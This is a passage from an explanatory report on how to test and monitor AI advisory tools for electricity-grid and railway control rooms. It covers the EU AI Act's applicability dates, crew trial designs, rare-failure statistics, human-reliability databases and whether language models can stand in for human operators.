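| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III | Articles 9, 14 and 15 begin to apply to safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I | Railway products still have no direct duties under Articles 9, 14 and 15 |

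Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A supplier that first sells a high-risk grid tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, while a tool first sold in January 2028 must meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

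If GridOptions counts as high-risk, the proposed version in which operators steer the search might be a significant enough change to end the exemption. But team performance can also change while the software stays the same. Operators who have received good advice for two years may check it less than they did in their first month, and under the exemption this would not trigger a new duty to test.

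## How many crews and scenarios a safety claim needs

Neither the US nuclear criteria nor the EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of crews for a test with operators. The number needed depends on the claim the test must support. One engineer was enough to show that ACAT's labels needed changing, but a company that claims its crews will almost never leave the grid insecure needs far more runs than any trial described so far. A hypothetical trial with eight crews shows how to learn the most from a small number of crews and what would remain uncertain.

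### A trial for a congestion adviser

Suppose a tool recommends switching actions to crews of two operators. The company compares four conditions:

- **Crew alone:** the operators use today's software and procedures.
- **Crew with tool:** the tool gives advice that a standalone test has shown to be right.
- **Crew with faulty tool:** researchers replace the tool's advice with a plausible error.
- **Tool alone:** the simulator carries out the advice automatically, after a realistic delay.

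The researchers write four congestion problems. Each has an A and a B version, which need the same number of actions by the same deadline but occur in different parts of the network. This keeps crews from reusing a remembered solution, as ACAT's participant did. Operators outside the trial should try both versions beforehand to check that they are equally hard.

| Crews | First half | Second half | Faulty advice in |
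|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | B versions, no tool | A versions, tool | 1A, 2A |
| 3, 4 | A versions, tool | B versions, no tool | 3A, 4A |
| 5, 6 | A versions, no tool | B versions, tool | 3B, 4B |
| 7, 8 | B versions, tool | A versions, no tool | 1B, 2B |

Half the crews start with the tool, to balance the effects of practice and tiredness. Four crews solve each version with the tool and four without it, and each version contains the planted error for only one crew. Each crew also does six short routine runs in which the tool's advice is correct, so it uses the tool in ten runs and gets faulty advice in one. If the main runs last 30 minutes and the routine ones 10, each crew needs five hours in the simulator, plus training.

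For the tool-alone condition, the researchers replay all eight versions without a crew. They also replay the planted errors. If carrying out a planted recommendation leaves the grid secure, the error was harmless, and accepting the recommendation does not show that a crew is unsafe.

Before any crew arrives, the company writes down what counts as a failure. Examples are a grid that is not N-1 secure after 30 minutes, a line that trips on overload, or customers disconnected when switching would have been enough. Otherwise, someone who sees a crew take 33 minutes may decide that 35 was a reasonable limit. The company also needs a rule for interrupted runs, such as repeating them with a spare scenario, because the Dutch crew study lost its performance data to interruptions. Whoever scores the logs should not know which condition each log came from.

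### What changes for railway dispatching

Each railway crew needs both a dispatcher and a signal setter. Runs also need to be longer, because most of the delay from a poor choice may appear an hour later. After the crew stops, the simulator should continue for perhaps two more hours under fixed rules, and it should include neighbouring areas, so that a crew can't improve its score by pushing delay past the end of its run or into another area.

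Matched versions of a scenario are easier to write where the timetable repeats hourly, because researchers can move the same conflict to another hour. Later breakdowns should occur at the same moments in every condition, including the replay of the tool alone.

Interlocking prevents most collisions, so a railway trial might count a deadlock, a train sent towards a closed track, or total delay above a set limit as a failure. Delay in minutes carries more information than a pass or a fail, so a trial that measures it can detect a change in ordinary service with fewer crews. Measuring delay does not reduce the number of crews needed to study rare events, such as a decision that blocks a main line for hours.

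### The arithmetic of rare failures

If each run has the same probability *p* of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too pessimistic for small *n*, so the table gives exact values, rounded.

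| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all eight crews in the invented trial recovered from their planted error, crews in general might still fail to recover nearly a third of the time. The Dutch study had 28 runs, from seven crews doing four sessions each. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 1,500 hours at half an hour per run. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs.

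Repeated runs by the same crew count for less, because a crew that never checks voltages after switching will make the same omission every time. A rough correction is

Effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same crew, from 0 to 1. With seven crews, four runs each and ρ = 0.3, 28 runs are worth about 15, and the bound rises from 10% to about 18%. Eight crews could complete 3,000 runs if each did 375, but even with a correlation of only 0.05, these would be worth about 152. The company needs more crews, and also more scenarios, since 3,000 runs of one overload reveal nothing about a different one.

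### What eight operators can detect

Trials can detect differences in time or workload with fewer people, especially if each operator works both with and without the tool and so serves as their own baseline. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the effect is real. For eight operators,

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.16 × s

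where *s* is the standard deviation of the operators' individual differences between the two conditions.

In the ACAT trial, the difference in time with and without the tool had a standard deviation of 4.8 minutes across scenarios, excluding the one solved from memory. If *s* is 5 minutes, a test with eight operators can reliably detect a change of 5.8 minutes. Detecting a change of 2 minutes would take about 52 operators. Averaging four scenarios per condition could cut the detectable change with eight operators to 2.9 minutes, but only if the variation comes from the scenarios. Extra scenarios help less if some operators really benefit more than others.

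Suppose *s* for workload is 15 points on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale. The trial can then reliably detect a change of about 17 points. If the tool raised workload by 10 points, the trial would miss the increase almost two-thirds of the time, and a company that reported "no significant increase in workload" would be misleading its operators.

Eight operators are too few to learn much about failures. If each attempts one matched problem with the tool and one without, the difference is significant only if at least six fail in the same condition and succeed in the other, with none doing the reverse, and only a disastrous tool would produce that result. If crews failed to recover from 10% of wrong recommendations, eight crews given one wrong recommendation each would still have a 43% chance of all recovering.

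### Testing where failures are likely

Concentrating runs on dangerous situations reduces the number needed. Suppose a large standalone test finds that the tool's advice is wrong on 1% of problems, and crews then recover in all 28 independent runs with wrong advice. Their failure rate in those situations is probably no higher than 10%, so wrong advice should lead to an unsafe outcome in at most about 1 in 1,000 problems (0.01 × 0.10). Without concentrating on dangerous situations, supporting the same claim would take 3,000 runs. Joint activity testing uses the same kind of weighting.

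The result assumes that the tool is wrong 1% of the time in service, as in the standalone test. If it is wrong twice as often, the risk doubles. The result also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and it leaves out failures that occur when the advice is right. The 28 independent runs would ideally come from 28 crews, because eight crews with three or four planted errors each would soon expect them.

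Researchers can also measure precursors, events that come before a failure and happen more often than failures do, such as noticing an overload late or finishing close to the deadline. Every run then provides information, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose crews take 20 minutes on average to secure the grid, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the limit is 30 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, crews will miss the limit in 0.6% of runs. If they follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail of slow runs, the figure is 1.6%. Results from eight crews can't show which curve is right, and neither accounts for a crew that never notices the problem.

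### Pooling records and human reliability analysis

*Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate for most actions in a nuclear control room at 1 in 100 or less. At 1 in 100, a crew that attempted an action 20 times would have only an 18% chance of making an error. The nuclear industry therefore pools records from training.

The main US database is SACADA, which the NRC developed with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant. According to the NRC's *Want to Improve Simulator Training?*, the plant has used the software since 2013 to design scenarios and debrief crews. Each data point records whether a crew satisfactorily performed one expected action, such as starting a pump by hand, and the circumstances, such as workload and time available. Azarm, Kim and colleagues used 25,784 data points in *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications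 of SACADA Database*. The NRC has published counts of trials and unsatisfactory results for each set of circumstances, with data up to March 2019.

Human reliability analysis uses such data to estimate how likely people are to make errors that matter for safety. The analyst divides a job into essential steps, estimates the chance of failure at each, and combines them:

P(job fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

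*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to an emergency in which a reactor loses its normal cooling and the crew has to pump in water and release heat another way. In one analysis, crews had failed in 2 of 155 comparable monitoring tasks, 4 of 1,169 decisions and 1 of 420 actions. The combined failure probability is 1.9%. Two other analyses of the same emergency, also based on SACADA, gave 3.9% and 6.1%.

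The threefold spread comes partly from disagreement about which steps belong to the job and which past tasks are comparable. For the decision step alone, two of the analyses gave estimates of 0.34% and 5.3%. SACADA can describe between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of circumstances for each type of task, so even a large database has few exact matches. The monitoring estimate is based on only two failures, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.6%.

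An AI tool also changes the job, so error rates for accepting its advice can't come from crews who worked without it. HuREX, a similar Korean database, has about 45,000 rows from one type of simulator. Kim and colleagues assume that the procedures and interface being analyzed match those in the data, and if they differ, the analyst must adjust the estimate. Two of HuREX's findings are still a useful warning for control rooms. Errors in gathering information were about 4.5 times as likely when crews had urgent extra tasks, and crews' own checks failed to correct 50% to 90% of errors, depending on the task.

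Pooling also depends on companies being willing to record mistakes. In its *Final Supporting Statement for Collection of Operator Simulator Training Data*, the NRC expected 15 of about 76 US nuclear power stations to volunteer for SACADA. *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025) reports that US utilities have been reluctant to record human failures in detail, let alone share them, because a failure reflects badly on the company.

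Grid companies could still build such a pool by planting errors in regular training. If 20 companies each had 15 crews, and every crew met one planted error a year, the pool would grow by 300 runs a year and reach 3,000 after ten years. By then, the tools that gave the advice in the early runs would probably be obsolete.

### Simulated operators

A simulated operator can complete thousands of runs without a control room. HUNTER, from Idaho National Laboratory, follows written nuclear procedures in a plant simulator. Factors such as stress change how long it takes over each step and how often it makes a mistake. Boring and colleagues report that it reproduces human performance faithfully in a variety of nuclear scenarios. They still call testing with real crews the gold standard, and they recommend HUNTER for finding scenarios to use in those tests. They acknowledge that the approach may not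 extend far beyond work governed by procedures. That is a serious limit for simulating grid operators, who often have to devise their own remedies.

Language models can play operators without a script, but there is only weak evidence so far that they behave like real operators. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A run passed if it matched the historical record on every criterion, including how long the crew took to correct its diagnosis. Of the runs that produced complete results, 43.5% passed for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

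Even those pass rates make the method look better than it is, because the researchers told each model its rank and how it tended to behave under pressure, and a hidden moderator corrected models that strayed from a historically plausible course. The simulated crews kept quiet about their doubts in every run, but their instructions encouraged deference, so their silence can't show whether a real crew would speak up. The share of incorrect procedures, the measure that caused all the failed runs, ranged from 0 to 100%.

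Wang and Hu (2026) tested reliance directly in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In an earlier experiment, 50 people had seen the start of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. The best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. It was off by 8.3 points on how reliance differed between subjects such as mathematics and law, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. One small model never relied on the AI, even where confident wording had led people to rely on it more than 80% of the time. The models were open, with up to 72 billion parameters, and well behind today's best, so newer models may do better.

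*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries who worked with AI agents on retail tasks. The simulated users made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't correct the errors by adding a fixed amount. If a control-room trial had the same pattern of errors, researchers would misjudge the point at which the team starts to fail.

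Ranking may be easier than measuring. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites work in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated operators could therefore help a grid company choose which 20 of 5,000 scenarios to give its crews. The company should add a few scenarios chosen at random, because crews would otherwise never face the problems that the simulated operators wrongly found easy.

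### Monitoring after deployment

Real operation eventually produces the large number of cases that a trial can't. A control room that handled 20 congestion problems a day would reach 3,000 in five months. Software could recalculate N-1 security after every switching action and flag cases where the grid stayed insecure too long, even if no line failed and no customer noticed. A staggered rollout would also allow comparison with control rooms that don't yet have the tool.

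Before launch, the company should decide what result would make it withdraw the tool. If the true rate of unsafe outcomes were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more in the first 300 problems would be only about 0.4%, so three would be a good reason to stop. But 300 problems with no unsafe outcomes would not rule out a rate of 1%.

Customers bear the risk while the company collects these data. Monitoring also misses errors that the software shares with the tool, such as a wrong forecast or an outdated model of the grid. The count partly starts again whenever developers update the tool or operators change how carefully they check it. A company that updates its tool every month may therefore never collect 3,000 comparable cases.
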